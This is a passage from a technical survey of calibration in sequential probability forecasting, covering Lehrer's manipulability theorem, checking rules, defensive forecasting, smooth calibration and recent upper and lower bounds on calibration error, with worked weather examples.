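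Foster and Vohra call a checking rule outcome-based if it selects days by the date and the past weather. It might select every prime-numbered day, or every day that follows the pattern dry, rain, dry. A forecast-based rule also uses the forecast just made, so it could select the even days on which the forecast is below 50%.

### An inspector who chooses by lot

Lehrer (2001), in *Any Inspection is Manipulable*, proved the result for outcome-based rules. In his setup, an inspector picks a rule at random from a distribution that the forecaster knows. For any such distribution, the forecaster has a method that gives the inspector, on every weather sequence, probability zero of picking a rule that the forecaster fails.

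For example, the inspector might toss a coin for every future date and check the dates that came up heads. This could produce any set of dates, including the exact set of rainy days, on which almost every forecaster fails. Lehrer's theorem implies that the sets on which this forecaster fails have total probability zero.

To extend the result to a countable list, suppose the inspector numbers the rules 1, 2, 3 and so on, and picks rule k with probability 1/2ᵏ. If the forecaster failed any rule on the list, that rule alone would give the inspector a positive probability of success, so the forecaster passes them all.

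Lehrer's forecaster is deterministic, and Oakes and Dawid proved that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. Lehrer's result is compatible with theirs because their counterexamples select days according to the forecast, which Lehrer's rules cannot do.

### Weighing the complaints

When each day is either rainy or dry, a short version of Lehrer's method is enough. It gives each rule k a positive weight w(k), with the weights adding up to 1, and keeps a running total S(k) of outcome minus forecast over the days the rule has selected. A positive total means it has rained more often on those days than the forecasts implied.

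Each evening, the forecaster adds up w(k) × S(k) over the rules that select the next day. The forecast is 100% if the sum is positive and 0% if it is negative. If the sum is zero, either forecast will do, and the example below uses 0%.

Suppose the list has only two rules, "every day" and "days after rain", each with weight 1/2. The first eight days might go like this.

| Day | Weighted sum | Forecast | Weather | Total for every day | Total for days after rain |
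|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | rain | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 100% | rain | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 100% | dry | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | rain | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | rain | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | rain | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 100% | dry | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 100% | dry | 0 | −1 |

By day 5, there has been one more rainy day than forecast over all days, and one fewer than forecast over the days after rain. The two rules have equal weights, so these errors cancel. If "every day" is the only rule, the method reduces to the one Vovk and colleagues described, in which the forecaster keeps the number of rainy days forecast within one of the number observed.

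To see why the method works, consider the weighted sum of squares

Q = w(1)S(1)² + w(2)S(2)² + w(3)S(3)² + …

Let m be the next day's outcome minus its forecast. Each rule that selects the day has its total changed from S(k) to S(k) + m, so its square grows by 2mS(k) + m². Altogether, Q grows by

2m × (the weighted sum) + m² × (the weights of the rules that select the day).

If the weighted sum is positive, the forecast is 100%, so m is 0 or −1. If the sum is negative, the forecast is 0%, so m is 0 or 1. The first term is therefore never positive, whether or not it rains. The second term is at most 1, because m² is at most 1 and the weights add up to 1.

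So after T days Q is at most T. Each part of Q is then also at most T, which gives

|S(k)| ≤ √(T/w(k)).

For a rule with weight 1/4, the sum of the forecast errors on the days it selects can't exceed √40,000 = 200 in absolute value over 10,000 days. If the rule selected 5,000 of those days, the average forecast on them differs from the frequency of rain by at most 200/5,000 = 0.04. This is certain for every weather sequence because the forecaster doesn't randomize.

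### Rules that select few days

The bound is less useful for a rule that is rarely active. Suppose a rule with weight 1/4 selects only the days whose number is a perfect square. In 10,000 days it selects 100, but the bound allows a total of 200. In a million days it selects 1,000, and the bound allows 2,000. However long the forecasting goes on, the bound never restricts the total for this rule.

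Lehrer avoids the problem by keeping a separate count for each rule, n(k), of the days that rule k has selected so far. In place of the total S(k), he uses the average miss, f(k) = S(k)/n(k), and divides it by n(k) + 1. The forecaster adds up w(k)f(k)/(n(k) + 1) over the rules that select the next day, and forecasts 100% or 0% depending on the sign of the sum.

The proof now follows the weighted sum of the squared averages. When rule k selects a day, f(k) moves by (m − f(k))/(n(k) + 1), so f(k)² changes by

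2m f(k)/(n(k) + 1) − 2f(k)²/(n(k) + 1) + (m − f(k))²/(n(k) + 1)².

The forecaster chooses each forecast so that the weighted sum of the first terms over the rules is never positive. The last term is at most 4/(n(k) + 1)², because misses and average misses lie between −1 and 1. Over infinitely many days, the last terms add at most 4 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 6.6, to the weighted sum.

The middle terms reduce the sum, which can't fall below zero, so their weighted total can't exceed 6.6 either. But if the average miss for some rule kept returning to 0.1, that total would be infinite. Each time the average reached 0.1, it would need at least 2.5% more selected days to fall back to 0.05, because one more day can hardly move an average over many days. Over those days the middle terms would add some fixed amount to their total. So the average miss can reach 0.1 only finitely often. The same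 is true of any other margin, so the miss tends to zero for every rule that selects infinitely many days, however sparse.

Lehrer proved the general theorem using an extension of Blackwell's approachability theorem to infinitely many scores. His theorem also covers distributions over uncountably many rules. The argument above covers them too if we replace the weighted sums with averages over the inspector's lottery.

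The argument doesn't say by which day the miss will be small. A compromise does, for all but the rarest rules. If the forecaster uses S(k)/(n(k) + 1) in his weighted sum, the same kind of accounting gives

|S(k)| ≤ √(n(k) × (1 + ln T)/w(k)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Over a million days, a rule of weight 1/4 that selects the square-numbered days then has a total of at most 243, which is an average miss of 0.24 on its 1,000 days. A rule that selects 100,000 days has an average miss of at most 0.024, against 0.02 under the original method, so common rules lose little.

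### A forecaster who is always certain

This forecaster gives only forecasts of 0% or 100%. He is calibrated on every set of days on the list but fails the ordinary check that Dawid started from.

In the persistent weather described earlier, the chance of rain is 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day. If the list contains both "days after rain" and "days after a dry day", the forecaster must say 100% on about 80% of the days after rain and 0% on the rest to pass. He chooses these days by looking at his own past misses, which have no bearing on tomorrow's weather, so after rain it rains on 80% of the days when he says 100% and also on 80% of the days when he says 0%. His calibration curve is shown below.

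| Forecast | Share of all days | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | one half | 32% |
| 100% | one half | 68% |

When he says that rain is impossible, it rains about one day in three. His average Brier score is 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 of someone who says 50% every day and twice the 0.16 of someone who says 80% on some days and 20% on others. Yet over all the days after rain, his average forecast equals the frequency of rain.

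To pass, the forecaster still has to adjust his average forecast to every pattern on the list. If the weather repeats dry, dry, rain, rain and the list includes the days that follow two dry days, he must eventually forecast a 100% chance of rain on practically all of those days, since it rains on every one.

The forecaster's forecasts of 0% or 100% depend on there being only two possible outcomes. Lehrer gives an example with three, which could be sun, rain and snow. He treats the choice of forecast as a small game between the forecaster and Nature, in which the past errors of each rule determine the payoffs. After one day, the game is rock, paper, scissors, and the forecaster's only safe choice is to give each outcome a probability of one third. With two outcomes, the corresponding game always has an extreme solution unless the errors cancel exactly, so the forecaster says 0% or 100%.

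To catch this forecaster, a checker can add his 0% days to the list. The forecaster uses only past weather, so an outcome-based rule can select these days by repeating his calculation. Adding that rule changes the weighted sum and therefore the forecasts, so the new forecaster has different 0% days. Lehrer concludes from Oakes's result that no countable list of outcome-based rules is complete enough that passing it guarantees passing all the others.

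Lehrer also allows rules that use past forecasts, which, like past weather, are known by evening. Perchet restates the theorem in this wider form and presents it as a limit on Oakes's and Dawid's counterexamples. A fixed method can pass any countable list of rules that ignore today's forecast, and the counterexamples depend entirely on a checker who sorts days by that forecast.

### Sorting each set by the forecast

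*Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, 2003) lets the rules for selecting days depend on the day's forecast as well as on past outcomes. It pairs each rule on any countable list of outcome-based rules with each of countably many bands that divide the scale from 0 to 1. Each pair selects a smaller set of days, such as the days after rain on which the forecast is at least 70% but below 80%. There are still only countably many pairs. The paper proves that a randomising forecaster can match the average forecast to the frequency of rain on all of these smaller sets, whatever the weather.

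The extra demand excludes a forecaster who is always certain. In persistent weather, the chance of rain on a day after rain is 80%, whichever band the forecast falls in. If a forecaster kept using a band between 0% and 10% on such days, it would rain on 80% of the days in that band, while the average forecast would be at most 10%. A forecaster who meets the demand can therefore use that band only finitely often after rain. With narrow bands, nearly all of that forecaster's forecasts for days after rain must be close to 80%.

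The weighted-sum method also stops working without a lottery, because the rules that select tomorrow, and therefore the weighted sum, now depend on what the forecaster says. Let A(p) be the sum's value if he forecasts p. He needs a forecast that makes A(p) × (outcome − p) zero or negative, whether it rains or not. A forecast of 0% works if A(0) is zero or negative, and a forecast of 100% works if A(1) is zero or positive. The difficult case is when A(0) is positive and A(1) is negative, which means that low forecasts have been too low and high ones too high. He then needs a forecast in between where A is zero.

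There may be no such value, because A jumps wherever one band ends and the next begins. Suppose A is 6 for every forecast below 50% and −3 for every forecast of 50% or more. If the forecaster says 49%, Nature sends rain, and A(p) × (outcome − p) is 6 × 0.51 = 3.06. If he says 50%, Nature keeps the day dry, and the product is −3 × −0.5 = 1.5. If Nature sees the forecast before choosing the weather, it can increase the errors whatever he says.

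So he draws between the two neighbouring values, saying 49% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. He picks these odds so that 1/3 × 6 and 2/3 × 3 are equal. The expected product is then

- if it rains, 1/3 × 6 × 0.51 − 2/3 × 3 × 0.50 = 0.02
- if it stays dry, −1/3 × 6 × 0.49 + 2/3 × 3 × 0.50 = 0.02.

Nature now gains only 0.02 in either case, and the gain shrinks in proportion to the distance between the two values. The forecaster can always find a suitable pair, because if A starts positive and ends negative on a list of values from 0% to 100%, it must change sign between two neighbours or be exactly zero at one of the values. If it is zero at a value, he announces that value. He doesn't have to try all the values. If A is positive at one value and negative at a higher one, he can check a value halfway between them, keep the half in which the sign changes, and repeat. For 101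 values this takes seven steps. Perchet credits Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan with noticing that this short cut works for Foster's calibration method, which uses the same kind of draw.

The earlier proof still works, with the expected value of Q in place of Q. Each band of a rule can have that rule's full weight, because a forecast falls in only one band, so the active weights never exceed 1. If the permitted values are Δ apart, the expected size of any total after T days is at most

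(√T + ΔT/2)/√w(k).

For 10,000 days, a weight of 1/4 and values 0.01 apart, the bound is 300. On a set of 5,000 days, the expected gap is therefore at most 0.06, compared with 0.04 for a rule that ignores the forecast. With values 0.001 apart, the bound falls to 210. Unlike in ordinary calibration on a grid, a finer list of values doesn't weaken the bound here, because the bands on which the checker judges the forecaster stay the same.

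V'yugin's lower bound for a fixed grid applies here too, so the forecaster must use ever finer values to bring the gap to zero.

### Other constructions

According to Vovk and Shafer, Smorodinsky and colleagues used von Neumann's minimax theorem to prove their theorem. Their forecaster, as Lehrer describes it, draws each forecast from a finite set of values. The weighted-sum method needs only two neighbouring values each day and includes a way to calculate the odds of choosing each.

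The rules of Smorodinsky and colleagues use past outcomes and today's forecast but not earlier forecasts, so they cannot select, for example, the days after a confident forecast failed. Vovk and Shafer extended the theorem to any countable list of rules that use everything announced so far, including today's forecast.

Their proof uses gamblers instead of the weighted totals. For each checking rule, a gambler who bets only on that rule's days has a strategy that makes him infinitely rich if the forecaster is miscalibrated on those days. The proof then pools the gamblers by dividing £1 among them, with half going to gambler 1, a quarter to gambler 2, and so on. The pool grows infinitely rich if any member does. By their theorem, a randomising forecaster can stop any one gambler from growing infinitely rich. The pool counts as one gambler, so the forecaster can stop it too and so pass every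 check.

*Calibration with Changing Checking Rules and Its Application to Short-Term Trading* (Trunov and V'yugin, 2011) gives a version with explicit error bounds. The forecaster calculates a precise number, then rounds it at random. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, a calculated forecast of 0.37 becomes 0.4 with probability 0.7 and 0.3 with probability 0.3, so the average announcement is still 0.37. The checker's other data are rounded in the same way.

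Their example concerns share prices, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A speculator buys a share at yesterday's price whenever the forecast for today's price exceeds it by some margin. The checking rule that selects the purchase days compares the forecast with a threshold that changes every day, so no fixed set of bands could describe it. If the forecasts are calibrated on the purchase days, the average price on those days is close to the average forecast, which is above the average price the speculator paid.

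For rules that compare the forecast with one other number, the expected total error over T days is at most ΔT + √T/Δ. This bound is smallest when Δ = T^(-1/4), where it equals 2T^(3/4). For a million days, Δ is about 0.03 and the expected error is at most about 0.063 a day. The bound holds for every set of combinations of forecast and data that a checker could choose, so the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance which sets will be checked. Each additional number the checker may use makes the bound grow faster with T, because the forecaster must keep track of every combination of rounded values.

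### How long a rule has to wait

The weights must add up to 1, so rules far down the list get very small weights. Under the basic method, if rule k selects every day, its average gap after T days is at most 1/√(T × w(k)), so the forecaster needs 100/w(k) days to bring this bound down to 0.1. The table compares weights that halve at each step with weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), which also add up to 1 but shrink more slowly.

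| Place in the list | Days needed, halving weights | Days needed, weights 1/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 10 | 102,400 (280 years) | 11,000 (30 years) |
| 20 | 105 million (287,000 years) | 42,000 (115 years) |
| 100 | about 10³² | 1.01 million (2,800 years) |

The order of the list therefore matters a great deal in practice, though not in the limit. A forecaster who suspects that the weather depends on the season should put the seasons near the top. Vovk and Shafer make a similar point about their pool of gamblers, which grows rich whenever one member does, but more slowly. They warn that a purely asymptotic guarantee becomes less relevant in practice when the pool includes too many strategies.

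No method can avoid this drawback completely. The first ten days contain 1,024 sets of dates, and a countable list can include a rule for each set, continued in some way after day ten. One of these rules selects exactly the rainy days among the ten, and on those days even a forecaster who correctly says 50% every day is off by 50 percentage points. A forecaster can eventually be calibrated on the days selected by all 1,024 rules because infinitely many later days can dilute the errors from the first ten.

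*Complexity-Based Approach to Calibration with Checking Rules* (2011) bounds the error by how many essentially different ways the rules can mark a sequence of days, rather than by the number of rules. Some infinite families of rules are simple by this measure, and a calibrated strategy exists for them too.

### Why no program can pass every computable check

Dawid proposed a list of every computable checking rule. The list is countable, so Lehrer's theorem gives a forecaster who passes every rule on it for every sequence. Lehrer mentions in a footnote that his forecasting scheme is not computable in this case.

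A program can make these forecasts as long as a program can list the rules one after another. The forecasting program brings in one new rule each day, so on day t it only has to add up the weighted totals of the first t rules. The totals are whole numbers and the weights are fractions, so it can determine the sign of the sum exactly. Rule k misses the first k − 1 days, which makes no difference in the long run.

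Now suppose that a program could list all the computable outcome-based rules. The forecaster built from this list would be computable. Let it rain exactly when he says 0%. A program can then work out from the past weather which days he will forecast at 100%, so one computable rule selects those days and another selects the rest. At least one of these two sets is infinite, and on it he is wrong every day in the same direction. But the rule that selects it is on the list, so he should be calibrated on it. This is a contradiction, so no program can list all the rules.

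The same argument shows that a forecaster must do more calculation than his checkers. A program can list all the rules that decide within t² steps on day t, by stopping every candidate program at that limit and treating no answer as "don't select". The forecaster who passes every rule on this list is computable, but he can't work within the same limit, because the rule that selects his 100% days would then be on his own list.

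Randomising doesn't remove the obstacle. Suppose the forecaster draws each forecast at random, and a program calculates the probability of each possible forecast from the past weather. His draw is secret, but anyone can run the program to find these probabilities. Suppose also that it rains on exactly those days when he is more likely than not to announce less than 50%. A computable rule can select those days. It rains on all of them, but his long-run average forecast there is at most 75%, because at least half of the forecasts are below 50%. On the remaining days it never rains, but his long-run average forecast is at least 25%. At least one of these two sets of days is infinite, and he is not calibrated on it.

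This weather is designed to defeat one forecaster, but V'yugin's coin-tossing program, mentioned earlier, defeats every such forecaster at once. Whatever odds a forecaster gives for the next day, exactly one of the two possible outcomes goes against those odds. When coin tosses decide the weather over a long run of days, about half the days will therefore go against any given forecaster, and V'yugin proves that long runs with noticeably fewer are extremely rare.

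So the program mostly tosses coins, but now and then it sets aside some probability for a particular long run in which about half the days go against one forecaster. It returns to each forecaster as often as necessary. The plan for these runs is computable, so a checking rule can pick out the days in them that will go against the forecaster. V'yugin shows that, on these days, the total error for forecasts below 50%, or for those of 50% and above, is at least 1/16 of the length of the record. A rough count gives the same figure. Half of the days go against the forecaster, and at least half of those, a quarter of the total, are of one kind, say rainy. On these he gives less than 50% at least half of the time, and is then off by at least 0.5, so the total error is at least 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16 of the number of days.

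The forecaster of Smorodinsky and colleagues also passes every computable check on this weather, so no program can calculate his odds from the weather alone. V'yugin's theorem covers forecasters who ignore their own past draws, whereas this one uses his. However, V'yugin notes that one could rewrite the method to use the past odds instead of the past draws, so that it depends only on the weather.

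A program can therefore be calibrated on any list of sets that a program can print, such as all the sets chosen by rules that run within a fixed time limit. No program can be calibrated on all computable sets, and someone checking the forecasts with a faster computer may find a set on which they fail.

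## Can a forecaster avoid randomising if the sets have soft edges?

The forecaster in the band example chose at random between 49% and 50% because the weighted sum A jumped from 6 to −3 at the sharp edge between two bands and was never zero.

Suppose instead that the checker shifts a day's weight gradually from the lower band to the upper one as the forecast rises from 49% to 50%, so that a forecast of 49.5% counts half in each. A now falls in a straight line from 6 to −3 and is zero at 49⅔%. The forecaster can announce 49⅔% openly, without randomising, because A(p) × (outcome − p) is then zero whether or not it rains. This is also the average of his old lottery, which gave 49% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3.

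By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that is positive at one forecast and negative at another must be zero somewhere in between. The forecaster says 100% if A is positive everywhere and 0% if it is negative everywhere. In every case A(p) × (outcome − p) is zero or negative, which is enough for the earlier proof. A check with weight w(k) therefore has a total error of at most √(T/w(k)) after T days. For 10,000 days and a weight of 1/4, this limit is 200, the same as for rules that ignore the forecast, and it always holds, not just on average.

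The checker's rule for selecting days has to be continuous only in the forecast. The checker can still select Sundays or days after rain sharply, because the forecaster knows whether tomorrow belongs to such a set before he chooses his forecast. So he can be calibrated on countably many sets of days without randomising, as long as the checker blurs the edges of the forecast bands within each set.

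### Measuring the error with soft edges

The smooth calibration error gives each day a weight f(p) that depends on its forecast:

smooth error = the largest possible value of Σ f(p(t)) × (a(t) − p(t)).

A weighting f may take any values from −1 to 1, as long as f(p) and f(q) differ by no more than p and q do. Two days with forecasts 0.002 apart therefore have weights that differ by at most 0.002.

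Under Dawid's rule, it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) has the forecaster respond by alternating between a number just above 50% and one just below. If he uses 0.501 and 0.499, his record after 1,000 days looks like this.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days forecast | Rainy days observed | Gap |
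|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.499 | 500 | 249.5 | 500 | +250.5 |
| 0.501 | 500 | 250.5 | 0 | −250.5 |

In sharp bins the total calibration error is 501, or about 0.5 a day, which is very poor. Under smooth weights the two gaps almost cancel, because the weights of the two groups can differ by at most 0.002. The smooth error is 250.5 × 0.002, or about 0.5 over all 1,000 days. If the forecaster had alternated between 0.4 and 0.6, the gaps would have been 300 and −300 and the smooth error 300 × 0.2 = 60, so errors at clearly different forecasts still count.

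Another way to put this is in terms of the distance from calibration, which is the smallest total amount by which one would have to change the forecasts to make them perfectly calibrated in hindsight. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), and Qiao and Zheng adapted it to daily forecasts in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024). In the example, changing all 1,000 forecasts to 0.5 is enough, a total change of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

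The smooth error is never more than twice the distance, but it can be much smaller. Suppose the weather over four days is dry, rain, dry, rain, and the forecasts are 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51. Qiao and Zheng show that the smallest total change that calibrates these forecasts is 0.04, made by moving all four to 0.5. The gaps for the two forecast values are +0.02 and −0.02, so the smooth error is only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The difference matters less over long records, because over T days the distance is at most twice the smooth error plus a term of order √T.

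Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (2008, first presented in 2004), call a forecaster weakly calibrated if the error per day tends to zero under every weighting of limited steepness. Foster and Hart (2021) define continuous calibration, which drops the limit on steepness. The checker divides each day among several bins, in shares that add up to one and vary continuously with the forecast, and the error must tend to zero for every such division.

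A forecaster can pass on every continuous weighting, even though there are uncountably many of them and no forecaster can pass on every one of uncountably many sets of days. If two weightings never differ by more than 0.01, the errors per day that they give never differ by more than 0.01 either. It is therefore enough to pass on the weightings whose graphs consist of straight lines between points with rational coordinates, which form a countable list. Every continuous weighting is as close as we like to one on the list, so a forecaster who passes on the whole list passes on them all.

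### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer reached the same method through betting. Each day a gambler announces how much he would stake on rain at every possible forecast, and the stake must vary continuously with the forecast. The forecaster looks for a forecast at which the stake is zero. If there is none, continuity means that the gambler either bets on rain at every forecast, and the forecaster says 100%, or bets against it at every forecast, and the forecaster says 0%. So the gambler never wins, whatever the weather. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* explains that they called this defensive forecasting because the forecaster defends himself against the gambler.

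*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) says that Levin essentially introduced the idea, and that Kakade and Foster, and also Takemura's group, later rediscovered it. The survey *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes forecasts derived "not by prognostication but by correcting past mistakes."

In the version that Vovk and colleagues tested, the forecaster adds up his past misses, giving more weight to days whose forecasts were close to the one he is considering. A past day gets 78% of full weight if its forecast was one percentage point away, and 0.2% if it was five points away. He then announces a forecast at which the weighted misses add up to zero. He finds it to within a tenth of a percentage point by halving the range of possible forecasts ten times.

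They ran this method on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin, followed by 1,000 dry days and 1,000 rainy ones. During the tosses, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule of succession, the formula (r + 1)/(n + 2) that the forecaster in Dawid's 1982 example uses. The method's forecasts fell fairly quickly during the dry spell, while Laplace's rule would still have given about 25% at the end of it. During the rainy spell they rose towards 100%, but stayed near 50% for a while on the way.

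A forecaster who doesn't randomise has no need to hide his forecast. Foster and Hart call a forecast leaky if Nature can see it before fixing the outcome. They prove that smooth calibration can still be guaranteed with leaky forecasts, using a method that needs only a fixed number of recent days and a finite list of forecasts. Calibration is therefore possible even when the forecast influences the outcome. Suppose a forecaster announces each morning what share of drivers will use a bridge, and a forecast of c makes the share 0.9 − 0.5c. To be calibrated, the forecasts must settle near 60%, the only forecast that equals the resulting share.

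With several roads, the intermediate value theorem no longer suffices. Kakade and Foster use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map of a solid ball, or of a similar region, into itself leaves some point where it was. Such points can be hard to compute, though this problem doesn't arise for rain. Hazan and Kakade, in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, show that a fast program with a low weak calibration error would give a fast way to find approximate Nash equilibria, situations in a game where no player gains much by changing strategy alone. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

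### What sorting by the exact forecast reveals

A forecaster who avoids randomising has no protection against someone who sorts the days by the exact forecast. Against Dawid's rule, a defensive forecaster's probabilities approach 50%, but it rains on every day when the forecast is slightly below 50% and on no day when it is at 50% or slightly above. Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who can read the forecasts only to a limited precision can't detect this. But a person who carries an umbrella exactly when the forecast is at least 50% gets wet on every rainy day.

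A user who wants sharp bins can privately round the public forecast at random, as Trunov and V'yugin have their forecaster do. Kakade and Foster show that her rounded forecasts are then calibrated in the ordinary, sharp sense, up to the size of the rounding. Nature may know the public forecast but must not learn how she rounded it until the outcome is fixed. Sharp calibration therefore still requires randomness, but the user can supply it instead of the forecaster.

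### Forecasts that name a short interval

In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas keep the sharp bins but let the forecaster name two neighbouring values, such as "40% to 50%". The checker then files the day under the value nearer the outcome, 50% if it rains and 40% if it doesn't. The two values must be close together, since otherwise the forecaster could say "0% to 100%" every day and never be wrong. Gupta and Ramdas compare such a forecaster to a bookmaker whose buying and selling prices differ slightly.

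The checker keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast for each of the values 0%, 10%, …, 100%. The total at 0% can't be negative and the total at 100% can't be positive, so there are always two neighbours where the lower total is zero or positive and the upper total is zero or negative. The forecaster names those two. If it rains, the checker adds zero or a positive amount to the upper total, and if it stays dry, zero or a negative amount to the lower one. Each change is at most 1 in size and never has the same sign as the total it is added to, so no total ever goes beyond 1 in size.

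With eleven values, the total calibration error never exceeds 11, so the error per day after T days is at most 11/T. Gupta and Ramdas prove that if a forecaster must draw a single number from a fixed grid, the error beyond the rounding allowance can't in general fall faster than 1/√T.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration*, turn this into an ordinary forecast. The forecaster works out the interval but announces only one endpoint, and it can be either one. After seeing the weather, he keeps his totals as if he had announced the endpoint the checker would have used.

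With values 1/m apart, the announced forecasts differ from these hindsight forecasts by at most 1/m a day, or T/m in all. The hindsight forecasts have a total calibration error of at most m + 1. Their distance from calibration is no larger, because replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the days it was used makes them calibrated. The announced forecasts are therefore at most T/m + m + 1 from calibration. Choosing m = √T makes this bound 2√T + 1, which is 2,001 for a million days, or about 0.002 a day.

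Qiao and Zheng had already proved that some forecaster achieves a distance of order √T, but their minimax argument didn't give a usable method. They note that Kakade and Foster's original analysis gives the weaker bound T^(2/3) for the smooth error. With sharp bins, no forecaster can guarantee an error of order √T.

### Why the square root is the best possible

If a fair coin decides the weather and the forecaster always says 50%, his error grows like √T. In a million days, the number of rainy days will typically be several hundred away from 500,000. Qiao and Zheng showed that he can avoid nearly all of this error by adjusting his forecasts slightly. Suppose that after half a million days there have been 500 more rainy days than he forecast. He now says 50.5% until the excess is gone, which takes about 100,000 days. His gaps are then +500 at 50% and −500 at 50.5%, and because the two forecasts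 are so close, the smooth error is only 500 × 0.005 = 2.5. He repeats this in ever shorter stages for the rest of the period, and his expected distance from calibration grows no faster than a power of log T.

Nature can force a larger error by no longer tossing the coin once the error is large, and then sending only rain or only sunshine so that the error can't shrink. Qiao and Zheng used this strategy to prove a lower bound of order T^(1/3), well short of √T. In November 2026, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) closed the gap. GPT-6 Astra developed part of the proof under Ji and Gu's guidance. In their construction, Nature also penalises the shading itself.

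Let S be the number of rainy days so far minus the number forecast. As long as S stays between −√T/3 and √T/3, Nature sets the next day's chance of rain to

1/2 + 3S/(4√T).

If S reaches either limit, Nature sends rain every day from then on when S is positive and sunshine every day when it is negative, so S never moves back towards zero. The error is then at least √T/3 on a check that gives every day the same weight.

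Suppose a million days are planned and S is 200. The chance of rain is 65%, so the forecaster must forecast 66% to bring S down by an average of 0.01 a day. In the check with weights f(p) = 1/2 − p, a 66% forecast has weight −0.16. The expected miss is −0.01, so the day adds 0.0016 to the error on average. If the chance of rain were 50%, he would forecast 51%, and the day would add only 0.0001. More rain than forecast makes further rain more likely, so correcting the excess requires forecasts far from 50%, where errors have more weight in this check.

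The forecaster can't avoid correcting. The chance of rain is always between 25% and 75%, so luck alone raises S² by at least 3/16 a day on average. To cancel this, the product of the amount he shades his forecast and the size of S must average at least 3/32. Each day's shading adds at least 3/(4√T) times that day's product to the error, so the error grows by at least 9/(128√T) a day on average, or about 0.07√T over the whole period. He can reduce this error somewhat by letting S grow, but the equal-weight check then detects the growth. Ji and Gu combine the two checks to prove that every forecaster's expected smooth error is at least (9/155)√T.

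For a million days that is 58, while the method of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues guarantees a smooth error of at most 4,002. The rate at which the error grows with the number of days is settled, but the constant factor isn't.

The lower bound also holds for forecasters who randomise, even if Nature has to fix all the weather in advance. Nature can play out the game beforehand against the forecaster's average forecast. In the few checks that the proof uses, replacing random forecasts with their average never increases the expected error. Randomising can therefore improve the guarantee for smooth calibration by at most a constant factor.

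## How much slower does calibration become as sets are added?

Checking calibration on many sets of days does not slow it much if the number of sets is fixed and none of them depends on the forecast. The total error then grows with the same power of T, the number of days, as in the ordinary check on all days. Three sets that depend on the forecast are enough to raise that power. Nobody yet knows the exact power for the ordinary check, although the known bounds on it have changed several times since 2020.

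### The ordinary check on all days

With sharp bins, honest rounding gives a total error of order T^(2/3), and Hart's argument extends that guarantee to a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather. For a long time, the best known lower bound was of order √T, the error that luck alone produces with a fair coin. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, proved that Nature can force an error of at least T^0.528. Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, raised this exponent to 0.54389. They also proved that a forecaster can do better than T^(2/3), but didn't work out by how much. Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent in October 2026.

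| Result | Total error after T days | For T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | at least T^0.5 | 1,000 |
| Qiao and Valiant | at least T^0.528 | 1,472 |
| Dagan and colleagues | at least T^0.54389 | 1,834 |
| Dai and Fishelson | at most T^0.662942288 | 9,500 |
| Honest rounding | at most T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The figures in the last column ignore constant factors, and the proofs of both improved lower bounds include a factor of 1/1440, so the exponents are more informative than the figures. The new upper bound takes about 10⁸¹ days to fall to half of T^(2/3), so its smaller exponent is of theoretical interest.

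### Why dishonesty can pay

Suppose a million days consist of 100 periods of 10,000 days, and the chance of rain is 1% in the first period, 2% in the next and so on up to 100%. A forecaster who always gives the true chance uses 100 different values. In a typical period, luck makes the number of rainy days differ from the forecast by about 31, so his total error is about 3,100. Over T days of this kind of weather, an honest forecaster's error is of order T^(2/3). But someone who says 50.5% every day has an error of only about 330, because all the days count toward a single gap, in which the luck of different periods largely cancels.

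Nature can prevent this as it does for smooth calibration, by sending only rain or only sunshine once the error is large. After 250,000 days, the person who always says 50.5% has forecast about 126,000 rainy days, but only about 32,500 have occurred. If Nature sends no more rain, this gap of almost 94,000 can never shrink. Qiao and Valiant show that, with sharp bins, Nature can make at least half of any error permanent by sending only rain from then on if the surpluses of rain add up to more than the deficits, and only sunshine otherwise.

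A forecaster can also repair old errors. Suppose he has said 50% for 10,000 days and it rained on 40 more days than he forecast. If the chance of rain now drops to 40%, he can remove this surplus by saying 50% for about 400 more days, since each day reduces it by 0.1 on average. If the chance rises to 60% instead, saying 50% adds to the surplus.

Nature should therefore raise the chance of rain after a surplus and lower it after a deficit, which Qiao and Valiant call sidestepping. The chance might go from 50% to 75%, then to 62.5% or 87.5%, and so on. But each step halves the remaining range. After twenty steps, all the remaining chances lie within about a millionth of each other, so the forecaster can use one value for all of them. Twenty periods don't produce an error much larger than √T, so to force a larger one, Nature needs many more periods and has to let the forecaster repair some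 of the errors.

### A game on a row of cells

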